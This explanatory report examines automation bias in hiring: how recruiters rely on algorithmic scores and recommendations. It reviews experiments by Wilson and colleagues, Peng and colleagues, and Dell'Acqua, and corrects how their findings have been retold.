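# Automation bias in hiring: how algorithmic recommendations shape the decisions people make

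## What recruiters see of a recommendation, and how its influence is measured

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation instead of checking for oneself, even when other evidence contradicts it. Psychologists first described it in pilots and industrial plant operators. It has become a question in hiring because employers now use software to filter, score, rank and summarise job applicants, and usually say that a person makes the final choice.

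In hiring, a recommendation is any algorithmic output that favours some candidates over others, such as a score, a rank, a shortlist, an evaluative summary or a label like "strong match". The people who act on it are usually the recruiter, who finds and screens candidates, and the hiring manager, who runs the team with the vacancy and tends to make the final decision. It is hard to tell how much the recommendation influenced their choices, because someone who picks the top-ranked candidate may have followed the ranking or may have read the CV and reached the same conclusion independently.

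### The hiring pipeline and its tools

A hiring pipeline is the sequence of stages from defining a job to making an offer, each of which removes or reorders candidates. In this report it has five stages: job design, sourcing, screening, interviewing and offer. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues, 2025) surveys the tools used in the pipeline, but it includes the job description in sourcing and adds a stage after hiring for evaluating employees.

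During job design, the employer decides what the work requires. Language models can draft the description and sometimes the criteria. Sourcing then builds the pool of candidates. Ad-delivery systems determine who sees the vacancy, and matching systems rank candidates for openings and openings for candidates, often by combining machine learning with keyword search.

Most rejections happen at screening. Questionnaires filter on hard requirements, such as a driving licence, or rank people with more years of experience higher. Some companies have candidates play games and use the results to estimate their soft skills or their resemblance to current employees. Others record candidates answering set questions on video, and a model infers personality or "hireability" from their words, tone of voice and facial expressions. Chatbots ask basic questions and schedule interviews.

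In the survey behind the Institute of Student Employers (ISE) report *How are employers using AI in early careers recruitment?* (2025), employers of UK graduates and apprentices reported that people alone run 94–100% of in-person interviews, group tasks, role plays and case studies. Interviewers may still base their questions on the results of a screening questionnaire. At the offer stage, software estimates how likely a candidate is to accept a given salary, and employers run background checks.

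These boundaries are loose. Fabris and colleagues point out that different firms may use the same CV-scoring algorithm to build the candidate pool or to narrow it. They also describe a feedback loop in which developers use data on how long employees stay and how well they perform to build the next round of sourcing and screening tools.

### How many employers use them

The most usable adoption figure comes from SHRM, the American association for human-resources staff, which surveyed its research panel in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026*. It found that 27% of organisations use AI in recruiting and 39% use it somewhere in HR. The data is unweighted, and SHRM gives the sample as 1,908 in one place and 1,722 in another, so the last digit of each percentage is not very reliable. The survey also counts employers rather than applicants. Among organisations with at least 5,000 staff,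 60% had AI in their HR function, against 33% of those with fewer than 100. Large employers receive far more applications each, so the share of applicants whose applications go through an AI recruiting tool is probably well above 27%.

There seems to be no evidence of similar quality on rejection without human review. The surveys that give a figure come from companies that sell help with CVs, and they contradict each other. In MyPerfectResume's *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut*, 65% of US hiring managers report that AI rejects applicants before any person looks at them. When Resume Genius asked a similar group a similar question, only 6% answered that AI can advance or reject people with limited human review, and another 19% that it screens some out by rules that humans set, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI*. The gap is too large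 to be sampling noise and presumably comes from the wording, since a manager can count a knockout question about work permits as "AI" in one questionnaire and as a human rule in another.

ISE distinguishes automation, which uses preset rules or benchmarks, from AI, which learns from data. Employers reported full automation for 57% of numerical reasoning tests and 53% of situational judgement tests, while AI-only systems accounted for 15% of game-based assessments and 8% of other psychometric tests. Failing a fully automated test does not necessarily end an application, but a survey limited to AI will miss many of the systems that can reject applicants.

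The best direct evidence comes from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, though it doesn't include a percentage. The ICO took evidence from over 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. It concluded in *Recruitment rewired* that many employers who automate recruitment are likely relying on decisions made by software without meaningful human involvement. These employers had volunteered to talk, which if anything should have made the findings more favourable. In its *Key findings*, the ICO adds that the tension between efficiency and human involvement was most noticeable where employers were rejecting people.

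### One vacancy from the recruiter's chair

In an invented example, a food wholesaler wants one graduate supply-chain analyst and receives 140 applications, which is about normal, as ISE (2026) counted 141 per graduate role. A question about driving licences removes 25 people, and an online numerical test with a pass mark removes 55 more. A matching tool scores the remaining 60 from 0 to 100 and sorts them.

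A recruiter opens a dashboard that lists candidates. The fourth candidate from the top has a score of 81, a green "strong match" label and a two-sentence summary that mentions a logistics internship and good spreadsheet skills. The recruiter reads the first twenty or so entries and sends eight to the hiring manager, who interviews five and makes an offer to one.

The score of 81 is a weighted sum of three marks, for the match between CV and job description, the numerical test, and a questionnaire on adaptability. This candidate's marks are 90, 70 and 60, which give 81 with weights of 60%, 30% and 10%. A rival with marks of 70, 80 and 95 gets 75.5. If the weights were 30%, 30% and 40%, the first candidate would drop to 72 and the rival would rise to 83, with no change in either candidate's abilities. The recruiter may have chosen the weights. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes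 "fit" scores based on weights the recruiter sets for qualities such as being adaptable or resourceful. But the hiring manager who reads the dashboard may never have seen the weights, and even the recruiter may not know which answers the software counts as evidence of adaptability.

The dashboard doesn't show an error rate either, so recruiters can't tell how often a candidate who scored 65 would have done the job as well as one who scored 81. The wholesaler can't easily find out, because it only sees the work of the people it hires. The dashboard also leaves out 80 applicants entirely, perhaps including someone who misread the licence question and someone who missed the pass mark by a point.

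Hughes, Konnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Problematizing the role of artificial intelligence in hiring and organizational inequalities*, reviewed the scholarship on such tools across computing, management, social science and law. They argue that AI can hide inequality in hiring unusually well because people accept it as legitimate from the start and cannot see how it works. This is an interpretation of the literature, not a measurement of what individual recruiters know. It fits the wholesaler, where nobody who sees the tidy ranked list has a reason to ask about the 80.

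Employers often answer such worries by pointing to a human in the loop, a person who can review and change an automated output before it takes effect. The wholesaler has one for 60 applicants but not for the other 80. Even for those 60, the reviewer may have little influence on the decision. Employers generally told the ICO that they required hiring managers to review the scores and select candidates by hand, but the regulator found that, in practice, employers were using the tools to make solely automated decisions.

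### Automation bias and its opposite

Lisanne Bainbridge, a cognitive psychologist who studied process control, described the underlying problem in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation". Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch the machine and step in when it fails. Watching is exhausting, and an operator who no longer runs the plant loses practice at running it. Operators are therefore less prepared for the rare times they must step in, and they need more training than the old job required. A recruiter who once read 140 CVs and now approves a ranking is in a roughly similar position.

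Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka coined the term "automation bias" in the 1990s, in research on cockpits. It described people's use of an automated cue as a shortcut instead of looking for information and weighing it. In one of their simulator studies, every pilot who received a false alert with an instruction to shut down an engine did so. Yet the same pilots insisted in an interview that they would never shut down an engine on such an alert, and would only reduce the power to idle. Recruiters who report treating the score as just one input among many may likewise rely on it more than they say.

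Those pilots made an error of commission by following wrong advice even though other available evidence contradicted it. An error of omission is the failure to notice something because the tool did not flag it. In a 2005 simulation, experienced air-traffic controllers had a device that warned them of conflicts between aircraft several minutes ahead. When the device failed, considerably fewer of them spotted the conflict than when they handled the traffic manually.

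At the wholesaler, the recruiter makes an error of commission by forwarding the "strong match" even though the CV, one click away, shows that the logistics internship lasted only two weeks. The recruiter also makes an error of omission by never opening the file of candidate 47, whose two-column CV the software scrambled. Omissions are much harder to catch in hiring. Two aircraft on a collision course will eventually be noticed, but a good applicant whose file nobody opens goes to work somewhere else, and the mistake stays hidden. The 80 people removed by the filters fit neither category. The recruiter had no chance to check them, so any mistake in removing them was a design error that vigilance could not have corrected.

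In a 2010 review of the experiments, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey tied automation bias to complacency, which means poorer detection of malfunctions under automation than under manual control. They traced both to where people put their attention. Both affect experts as well as novices, and training does not easily remove either. It is unclear how much of this applies to recruitment, because a recruiter has only a CV and their own opinion to check a recommendation against, whereas a pilot has instruments that can show within seconds that an alert is false.

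People also make the opposite error, algorithm aversion, which is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice when they would accept the same advice from a person or when it is better than their own judgment. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named it in 2015, after experiments in which people who had seen a forecasting algorithm make mistakes became less willing to use it, even when they had also seen it outperform a human forecaster. However, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported in 2019 that people often give more weight to advice when they believe it comes from an algorithm. A recruiter may lean toward or against an algorithm's advice, and this may change from day to day.

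### Agreement and influence

Agreement is how often the person's choice matches the recommendation, whatever the reason. An employer can read it off its logs. Influence is how much the choice changes because of the recommendation, and it needs a comparison that the logs do not contain:

influence = P(select | recommended) − P(select | not recommended), for the same candidate

The first term is the probability that the recruiter selects a candidate when the tool recommends them. The second is the probability that the recruiter selects the same candidate when the tool does not recommend them. Keeping the candidate the same separates the effect of the recommendation from the effect of differences between candidates.

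Suppose 50 strong and 50 weak candidates apply, and the tool recommends exactly the strong ones. Two recruiters each go through the full list. The table shows each recruiter's chance of selecting a candidate, including in the two situations that never arise while the tool is working properly, where a strong candidate is not recommended or a weak one is.

| | Recruiter A | Recruiter B |
|---|---|---|
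| Strong candidate, recommended | 90% | 90% |
| Strong candidate, not recommended | 88% | 15% |
| Weak candidate, recommended | 12% | 85% |
| Weak candidate, not recommended | 10% | 10% |
| Agreement with the tool | 90% | 90% |
| Influence of the tool | 2 points | 75 points |

Both recruiters select 45 of the 50 strong candidates and turn down 45 of the 50 weak ones, so both agree with the tool 90 times in 100. Recruiter A decides from the CVs and would have chosen almost the same people without the dashboard, while Recruiter B follows the labels. Their logs look identical because logs provide data only for the first and fourth rows.

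Comparing those two rows gives an apparent effect of 80 points (90% minus 10%) for both recruiters. But for Recruiter A, 78 of those points arise because the recommended candidates were better. Filling the middle rows requires changing the recommendation while keeping the candidate the same. One recruiter can't judge the same file twice with a fresh mind, so researchers assign the recommendation at random across many recruiters or files and compare averages.

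An average can hide influence in opposite directions. If half the recruiters move 30 points towards the recommendation and the other half, out of aversion, move 30 points away from it, the average shift is zero even though the recommendation influenced every recruiter. The measured effect also depends on the baseline. Suppose a recruiter picks a certain candidate 50% of the time with no tool, 60% with a "strong match" label and 20% with a "weak match" label. The gap between the labels is 40 points, but the "strong match" label adds only 10 points compared with no tool. When several tools are used in sequence, an experiment on a later one covers only the candidates whom the earlier ones let through.

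A recommendation can strongly influence a recruiter without causing automation bias. Suppose a tool sorts strong candidates from weak ones correctly 85% of the time, a recruiter working alone does so 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree about 36% of candidates, and the tool will be right in 71% of those disagreements (0.85 × 0.30 = 0.255, out of 0.36). A recruiter with no other evidence should therefore follow the tool. One who always overrules it shows algorithm aversion, will be wrong in 71% of the disagreements, and will lose the employer good candidates. But if the recruiter has evidence about a particular case, such as a certificate in the file that the software has listed as missing, following the tool despite that evidence is automation bias, however accurate the tool is on average.

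Sensible reliance therefore differs from bias in that a recommendation has less influence when it is wrong. Recruiter B moves 75 points for both a strong candidate and a weak one, even though the CV is available each time. To detect this, a researcher has to mix wrong recommendations in with right ones and know independently which candidates deserved to be chosen. Researchers almost never have that knowledge for real vacancies.

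## An experiment in which people copied biased recommendations

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) used invented applicants who were equally qualified. A simulated AI recommended some of them, and the experiment varied which race it favoured. People's choices shifted a lot with the recommendations, and the candidates' merits could not be the reason because they were equal. The experiment is now known for its 90% figure, which several of those who cite it have misread.

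### Four good candidates for three places

The researchers recruited 575 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and got usable data from 528. Each participant screened candidates for four vacancies. Some saw only high-status jobs, such as nurse practitioner and sales engineer, which paid $110,000 to $135,000 a year, and the rest saw only low-status jobs, such as housekeeper and usher, which paid $30,000 to $35,000. The study used eight occupations of each kind.

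For each vacancy, participants had four minutes to read a short job description and five CVs and to choose three men to interview. Four of the men were qualified. Two of them were White, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. The fifth man, whose CV was for a different occupation, was included to disguise the purpose of the study and to catch people who weren't paying attention.

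ChatGPT-4o wrote the work histories, and 40 other Prolific users rated how well each one suited the job. The researchers kept the four most similar histories for each occupation, though the ratings of the four for home health aides still differed noticeably. They then added names and club memberships that signalled race, such as the name Jamal Washington and a past role as treasurer of a Black student union. White candidates had no explicit racial label, because a White student group might have suggested white supremacism.

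The first vacancy had no AI recommendations. For the other three, shown in random order, a green tick or a red cross showed whether the AI recommended each candidate. Under neutral advice, the AI recommended one White and one non-White candidate. Under severe bias, it recommended only the two candidates of one race.

In the moderate condition, the simulated AI's bias was based on that of real language models. To measure that bias, the researchers used three models that turn a text into a vector, a list of numbers representing its meaning. They gave the models the job descriptions and thousands of versions of the CVs with different names and memberships, ranked the CVs by how closely each vector matched that of the job description, and counted how many of the top 10% belonged to White candidates. Averaged over the three racial comparisons, White candidates made up 73.7% of this group for high-status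 jobs and 76.5% for low-status jobs, compared with the 50% an unbiased model would have given. The simulated AI favoured White candidates at those rates. Other participants saw the same rates reversed in favour of non-White candidates, to test whether people would also follow a bias that the real models did not have.

### How closely people followed

A participant who rejected the unqualified man chose three of the four good candidates, so most of the people chosen were of one race. The table shows the probability that this majority was White, next to the rate at which the AI favoured White candidates.

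| AI recommendation | High-status jobs: AI | High-status jobs: people | Low-status jobs: AI | Low-status jobs: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% | – | 41.4% |
| Neutral | 50.0% | 48.8% | 50.0% | 53.7% |
| Moderate bias towards White | 73.7% | 75.0% | 76.5% | 70.4% |
| Severe bias towards White | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% |
| Moderate bias towards non-White | 26.3% | 25.0% | 23.5% | 22.7% |
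| Severe bias towards non-White | 0% | 9.3% | 0% | 13.8% |

When the AI was moderately biased, people's choices closely matched its recommendations. The gap was at most two points for high-status jobs, whichever group the AI favored, and at most about six points for low-status jobs. When the AI was severely biased, people's choices were 9 to 15 points less biased than its recommendations. In high-status jobs, reversing the direction of a severe bias changed the probability of a White majority by 81 points, and reversing a moderate bias changed it by 50.

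The evidence is stronger for severe bias, where all eight comparisons with a baseline (no AI or neutral advice) were statistically significant, than for moderate bias, where five of the eight were. Participants' average choices closely matched the average recommendations, but this doesn't prove that individuals followed the ticks they saw. The results under neutral advice don't settle this either, because choices would split evenly whether participants followed the advice or ignored it.

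The researchers also had to discard a third of their 2,300 trials, leaving 1,526. They dropped 345 in which the participant chose the unqualified man, and another 429 because of an error in the proportions of recommendations that the first wave of participants saw. The first exclusion may slightly exaggerate how often people followed the AI's advice. The AI never recommended the unqualified man, so anyone who chose him when shown advice was going against it.

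### What the 90% means

The table's well-known figure of 90.4%, like the 90.7% when the AI favoured non-White candidates, is the predicted probability that a participant favoured one racial group for high-status jobs when the AI recommended everyone qualified in that group and nobody else. It is not the share of all recommendations that people followed. About half of the participants would have favoured that group without the AI, so the severe bias changed roughly 40 choices in every 100. Participants had to choose three people when only two had ticks, so everyone chose at least one person the AI had marked with a red cross.

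The University of Washington's press release linked the 90% figure to severe bias, but described it as how often choices "followed the AI picks". The headline of Norton (2026), *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*, then omitted the severe-bias condition and wrongly called the participants recruiters. The trade publication HR Dive also called them "human recruiters". By September, *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), a research paper, had given "up to 90%" as the result for moderately biased AI, where the highest rate was actually 77%.

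### People who thought little of the advice

After the screening, participants rated the AI's recommendations. Only 8% called them poor and 15% unimportant, but many of these people had still shifted their choices toward them. When severe bias favoured non-White candidates for high-status jobs, participants who rated the recommendations poor were 44.6 percentage points less likely to favour White candidates than they were without AI.

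Among participants who called the advice unimportant, severe bias that fitted racial stereotypes, with White men recommended for the well-paid jobs and non-White men for the badly paid ones, changed choices by only 4 points on average, while severe bias against the stereotypes changed them by 49.3 points. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people recognise a familiar kind of bias more easily and discount it.

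That is plausible, but 15% of 528 is about 79 people, or roughly twenty per group when divided by job status and direction of bias. The analysis was also exploratory. A safer conclusion is that a low opinion of a tool doesn't reliably protect people from it, just as stated caution didn't protect the pilots in Mosier and Skitka's simulator.

### The implicit association test as a remedy

The experiment also tried a remedy, the implicit association test, which measures how strongly someone connects two ideas by timing how fast they sort words and pictures. A participant might press one key for White faces and words like "competent" and another for Black faces and words like "incapable". Then the pairings swap. Sorting faster under the first pairing is taken as a sign that the participant associates White people with high status. The test takes about five minutes, and some employers already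 use it in training on unconscious bias. The researchers randomly assigned participants to take it before or after the screening.

Those who took it first showed a 13.0% higher preference for Black candidates and a 12.7% higher preference for Hispanic candidates in high-status jobs, and a 12.6% lower preference for Asian candidates in low-status jobs. All three shifts run against the stereotype. The press release summarised them by saying that bias "dropped 13%", and Norton said participants more often selected candidates the AI was biased against.

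The statistics do not support either description. Taking the test first did change how differently people treated high-status and low-status jobs (p = .006), but none of the follow-up comparisons between pairs of conditions was significant, and the overall effect includes the trials without AI. The two terms in the analysis that would have shown whether the test changed people's response to the recommendations were not significant (p = .058 and p = .62).

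Participants' scores on the test didn't predict their decisions, so if the effect is real, it may simply come from reminding people about race. Someone who has just spent five minutes sorting Black and White faces may also guess what the researchers are studying. If the test pushes recruiters towards non-White candidates, it would help correct for a tool that favours White candidates but make things worse with a tool biased the other way, and recruiters usually don't know which kind they have.

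### When copying costs nothing

Because the four good candidates were equally good, following the AI did not make participants' choices worse. They had to leave someone out, and the CVs gave them no reason to prefer one man over another, so it was reasonable to use a red cross to decide. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the recommendations influenced people, but much weaker evidence of automation bias, because no CV in the study contained evidence against a recommendation.

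The racial pattern in the recommendations could count as some evidence, but participants saw very little of it. Each saw severely biased recommendations only once. A fair AI that picked two of the four good candidates at random would pick two of the same race a third of the time (two of the six possible pairs). For low-status jobs, the moderate and severe recommendations each participant saw were even biased in opposite directions. Kyra Wilson said in the press release that "unless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases". The experiment hardly tested obvious bias, though she may well be right about it. A recruiter who uses the same tool for months has far more chance to spot a pattern, but may also stop looking for one.

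Copying biased recommendations can do candidates a lot of harm even when it does the employer none. With no AI, about 75% of qualified candidates of either race got an interview for the high-status jobs, because three places went to four equally qualified people. The probabilities in the table imply that moderate bias towards White candidates changed this to 87.5% of White and 62.5% of non-White candidates, and severe bias to 95% and 55%. A group's selection rate is the share of its candidates who pass a stage, and its impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest group's rate. The impact ratio fell from about 0.99 with no AI to 0.71 with moderate bias and 0.58 with severe bias. Near-ties must be common when 60 people apply for one graduate job, so a tool that breaks them all the same way can exclude many people without the employer noticing a drop in quality.

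It is less clear how far the size of the effect carries over to working recruiters. The researchers did not select participants for their profession. 39% reported a small amount of experience in hiring or managing employees, and such experience did not significantly predict decisions. But the question combined hiring with managing, so this result can't replace a test on professionals. Participants also earned the same $8.65 whatever they chose and would never have to work with the person they picked. Recruiters may be more careful because they have more at stake, but they often have more CVs to review, which could make them rely more on recommendations.

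The participants' fairness without AI is also slightly suspicious. Wilson and colleagues note that Bertrand and Mullainathan's 2004 field experiment found that CVs with White names got 50% more callbacks than those with Black names. The near-even split in the new experiment might reflect real progress since then, or participants might have been on their best behaviour because half of the good CVs had a racial label printed on them.

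People saw the AI's recommendations only as ticks and crosses. A fluent written summary might persuade people more, while a numerical score might make unequal treatment easier to see. The "realistic" moderate rates come from three models built on the same base model, so they reflect how only one family of models treats these CVs. Commercial hiring tools may be more or less biased.

### Experiments in which people softened or amplified the bias

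In *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring*, Peng, Nushi and colleagues (2022) showed eight real professional biographies to workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. They asked the workers to pick the four that belonged to, for example, surgeons rather than other physicians. The researchers knew the right answers because they had cut the job title out of each biography. Some workers had no help, while others saw picks made by a simple model based on word counts, a neural network or a coin flip, all in the same interface.

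The workers found 52–61% of the right people on their own, depending on the occupation. They found 61–70% with the neural network's help and 66–75% with the word-count model's. The two models scored 78–89% by themselves, so the workers would have done better by simply copying them. Yet they accepted 70–81% of the word-count model's wrong answers. They therefore relied on that model too little overall but too much when it was wrong, as one would expect if they could not tell its good picks from its bad ones.

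Even the coin flips influenced workers' answers. Workers without help got 39–48% of the biographies wrong, while those who saw a coin flip got 56–67% wrong when the flip was wrong. Their overall accuracy barely fell, because the coin flip led them towards the right answer about as often as the wrong one.

The effect on gender bias depended on the model. Peng and colleagues measured this bias as the difference between the shares of qualified women and qualified men that people found. When choosing surgeons, unaided workers favoured men by 6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. With the word-count model, they favoured men by 16 points, the same as the model's own bias. When choosing paralegals, unaided workers favoured women by 9 points. This rose to 15 points with the word-count model and fell to 3 with the neural network.

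The paper describes the neural network as unbiased, but its results show a significant gender gap for that model in three of the six occupations. For paralegals, one of the three, the network favoured women by 11 points while the people using it showed almost no gender preference, which can't be explained by a fair model correcting people's bias. The researchers suggest that people follow word-based recommendations more readily because they understand them, although the workers saw no explanations. Some of the differences may be noise, as the coin flip also produced a significant 13-point preference for male surgeons.

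People resisted bias somewhat more when it took the form of a numerical score. In *Michael is better than Mehmet* (Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, 2024), 260 German speakers reviewed an algorithm's scores for applicants to two technology jobs. Of these participants, 78.5% had no experience in human resources. For half of the participants, applicants with Turkish names and photos scored 10% lower than equally qualified Germans. Participants could correct every score with a slider.

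Participants who saw the biased scores made larger changes than those who saw unbiased ones, averaging 11.82 against 9.45 on the study's measure. On the whole, their changes worked against the bias, but compared with the edits in the unbiased group, they closed only about 4 points of a gap of roughly 10. When asked directly, 41% of the biased group reported a bias in favour of Germans, but so did 12% of the unbiased group, so some of the 41% were probably guessing.

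This result may differ from Wilson and colleagues' because the recommendations were displayed differently. When two similar CVs have scores ten points apart, the gap looks like a mistake, and people can partly correct it with a slider. A tick next to one of the CVs looks like an ordinary choice, and participants can only accept or reject the candidate.

Professionals may follow AI advice less often, but it isn't clear that they handle biased advice better. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues gave fair or discriminatory AI advice to 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. According to the European Commission's summary, the professionals were equally likely to follow either kind. An earlier account by the EU Policy Lab (2024) reports that they largely ignored the advice. Both findings can be true, since people who ignore most advice will ignore fair and discriminatory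 advice alike. They suggest that the almost perfect compliance in the American experiment doesn't occur everywhere. In another German experiment, reported in *Applying XAI to an AI-based system for candidate management to mitigate bias*, participants were less likely to choose a foreign-race candidate when the AI recommended him, possibly out of algorithm aversion.

In 2026, nobody appears to have published a direct replication of Wilson and colleagues' experiment. The closest new work is *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), which found that recruiters searching by hand on a real recruitment platform produced lists with a fairer gender balance than AI alone did.

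## An experiment in which recruiters worked with more and less accurate AI

In Wilson and colleagues' experiment, the qualified candidates were equally good, so copying the AI could not make the shortlist worse. Most real vacancies attract people of varying ability, which gives recruiters a reason to check the tool's work. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua (2022) argued that they have less reason to check as the tool improves. Recruiters who know that a tool is usually right may stop reading applications, miss its remaining mistakes, and become less accurate than colleagues with a worse tool. He modeled this argument mathematically, then ran an experiment with professional recruiters.

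### When checking isn't worth the effort

In the model, every candidate is either good or bad, and the recruiter decides whether to hire them. The tool gives each candidate a signal s between 0 and 1. The tool's precision is a number, a. When a = 1 the signal is pure noise. As a grows, the signals of good candidates bunch up near 1 and those of bad candidates near 0. (The probability density is a·s^(a−1) for good candidates and a·(1−s)^(a−1) for bad ones.) If half of all candidates are good, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a candidate with signal s is good, which is called the posterior:

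posterior = s^(a−1) / [s^(a−1) + (1−s)^(a−1)]

In the model, the recruiter can either act on the posterior or check the application, which always reveals the truth but has a cost C. A correct decision is worth 1, so C = 0.1 means that checking costs a tenth of that value. If the posterior is 4%, rejecting the candidate without checking is a mistake 4% of the time, and the expected loss of 0.04 is smaller than the cost of checking. If the posterior is 30%, the expected loss rises to 0.3, so checking is better. In general, the recruiter checks only when the posterior is between C and 1−C, here between 10% and 90%.

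A more precise tool pushes posteriors towards 0 and 1, so fewer of them fall in the range where the recruiter checks the candidate. With a = 2, a candidate with a signal of 0.2 has a 20% chance of being good, and the recruiter checks. With a = 2.74, the same signal gives an 8% chance, and the recruiter rejects the candidate without checking.

The combined error of recruiter and tool depends on s*, the lowest signal at which the recruiter still checks:

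r = (C/(1−C))^(1/(a−1))

s* = r/(1+r)

combined error = (s*)^a

The last line holds because a good candidate gets a signal below s*, and is wrongly rejected, with probability (s*)^a. By symmetry, a bad candidate gets a signal above 1−s*, and is hired, with the same probability. For a = 2 and C = 0.1, r is 1/9, s* is 0.1 and the error is 0.01, or 1%. The table gives the results for four tools. Its last column is the recruiter's total loss over 100 applications, counting 1 for each wrong decision and 0.1 for each check.

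| Tool's accuracy on its own | a | Applications the recruiter checks | Combined error | Recruiter's loss per 100 applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (pure noise) | 1 | 100% | 0% | 10.0 |
| 75% | 2 | 80% | 1.0% | 9.0 |
| 85% | 2.74 | 49% | 1.6% | 6.5 |
| 97% | 5 | 10% | 0.7% | 1.6 |

The combined error rises and then falls because, as the tool gets more accurate, recruiters decide more applications without reading them, but fewer of those decisions are wrong. Between the 75% tool and the 85% tool, the share of applications decided unread rises from 20% to 51%, while the error rate among them falls only from 5% to about 3%. Between the 85% tool and the 97% tool, the unread share less than doubles, to 90%, while the error rate among them falls by about three quarters, to below 1%. With these numbers, the combined error is highest when the tool is right about 85% of the time, which is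 the accuracy of the better tool in the experiment.

Nobody in this model is lazy or biased. The recruiter's loss shrinks with every improvement in the tool, even when mistakes increase, because the time saved outweighs the extra mistakes. An employer who pays for that time and minds mistakes as much as the recruiter does should also benefit. The employer has a problem only if a wrong decision harms the firm more than it harms the recruiter, which is likely in practice because the recruiter won't have to work with the person hired.

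The model also makes algorithm aversion look useful. Recruiters who underrate the tool check more often than they should, and since every check reveals the truth, their decisions can only get better. Dell'Acqua acknowledges that assuming checks always reveal the truth rules out cases where a recruiter overrules a tool that is more accurate than they are. He suggests that in a more realistic model, checking would help without giving certainty, and the accuracy of decisions would still fall before rising as the tool improved.

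### 44 applications and a maths score

Dell'Acqua needed candidates whose ability he knew, so he built job applications from the OECD's survey of adult skills, which includes a maths test. He told recruiters that the vacancy was for a software engineer and that they should judge candidates on mathematical ability alone. A decision was correct if the recruiter chose to interview someone who scored above a threshold on the test, or turned down someone who scored below it.

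He hired 181 recruiters through an online freelancing platform at their usual rates, which averaged about $40 an hour. All had at least a year's experience, and most lived in the United States. The job advert came from a supposed consultancy screening applicants for a large client, so the recruiters had reason to think the candidates were real. They could also earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy, unlike the participants in Wilson and colleagues' study, whose pay was fixed.

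Each recruiter had an hour to review 44 applications. The screen showed the candidate's name and buttons that opened parts of the CV, so the software could record clicks and time. For each application, the recruiter chose whether to interview the candidate and gave a confidence rating from 1 to 5. Recruiters could pick as many candidates as they wanted.

Dell'Acqua randomly assigned the recruiters to work with a perfect tool that reported the right answer, a tool that was right about 85% of the time, one that was right about 75% of the time, or no tool. The two imperfect tools came from an earlier experiment in which about 400 software engineers had written algorithms to predict maths ability from the same survey. The 85% tool was the best of those algorithms, and the 75% tool combined two mediocre ones. Recruiters read a description of their tool's accuracy before they started.

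All the recruiters judged the first four applications without help. Those who had a tool received recommendations for the next eight. After each of these twelve decisions, the recruiters learned whether they had been right. The results come from the remaining 32 applications, for which they got no feedback. After dropping 19 recruiters who failed an attention check, Dell'Acqua had 5,184 decisions by 162 people, or about 40 per condition.

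### What the recruiters did

The table adds the estimated effect of each tool to the average for recruiters who had none.

| Tool | Correct decisions | Confidence-weighted score (1–10) | Seconds per application | Clicks per application | Agreement with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 7.08 | 20.2 | 8.1 | – |
| 75% accurate | 75.4% | 7.37 | 30.2 | 8.7 | 53% |
| 85% accurate | 74.4% | 7.16 | 18.8 | 8.2 | 74% |
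| Perfect | 84.8% | 7.84 | 18.8 | 8.1 | 85% |

The experiment's headline result, that recruiters did better with the less accurate AI than with the more accurate one, has weak statistical support. The difference in decision accuracy was one percentage point, which is far from statistically significant (p = 0.52). The result came close to significance only on a confidence-weighted score, which gives 10 for a correct decision made with extreme confidence and 1 for a wrong decision made with extreme confidence. The gap on that score was about 0.2 points (p = 0.06, or 0.05 after adjusting for recruiters' experience and their accuracy on the first four applications).

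Dell'Acqua registered both measures in advance, so he didn't pick one because it gave the result he wanted. But a recruiter can score higher on the second measure by being more confident when right or less confident when wrong, without changing any decisions, and only the decision determines whether a candidate gets an interview.

Retellings have made the result sound much stronger. According to Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with no AI. In the table, the recruiters with high-quality AI did 2.1 points better, though that difference isn't significant either. HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* (2026) calls the results "clear and striking" and repeats a claim from Dell'Acqua's abstract that recruiters with the weaker tool learned to work with it and improved. But in his own comparison of the two halves of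 the task, the weaker tool raised accuracy by almost the same amount in the first half (3.3 points) as in the second (3.1 points).

The time result is much more solid. The weaker tool made recruiters about ten seconds slower on each application than anyone else. The better tool left effort about the same, although the paper's title suggests that a good tool sends people to sleep. Recruiters who had it were only 1.4 seconds faster than those with no tool, which is well within the noise, and the number of clicks didn't differ significantly between any of the conditions.

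This pattern doesn't fit the model very well. In the model, a recruiter with no useful tool checks everything and so works hardest, while one with a perfect tool doesn't check at all. In the experiment, people with the perfect tool opened as many parts of the CV as people with no tool. Those with the weaker tool may have spent the extra time deciding what to do when they disagreed with its recommendation, which the model leaves out.

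Dell'Acqua also reports that the weaker tool's benefit came mainly from experienced recruiters. The tool raised correct decisions by 3.1 points among the 113 recruiters who described themselves as having considerable experience in human resources, and by 0.4 points among the other 49. But the second group had only about a dozen people per condition, and the uncertainty around the two estimates is larger than the difference between them. The same is true for the perfect tool, which helped experienced recruiters less than the others (10.9 points against 16.8). Experienced people plausibly trust their own judgement more, but the experiment is too small to show it.

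### The tool alone would have done better

In *Human-AI collaboration*, the economist Jason Collins (2024) compared each tool's accuracy alone with its accuracy when a recruiter made the final decision. The better tool was right 85% of the time alone, but only about 74% with a recruiter. The weaker tool was right 75% of the time alone and about 75% with a recruiter. For the most accurate decisions, the employer in this experiment should have used the better tool without recruiters.

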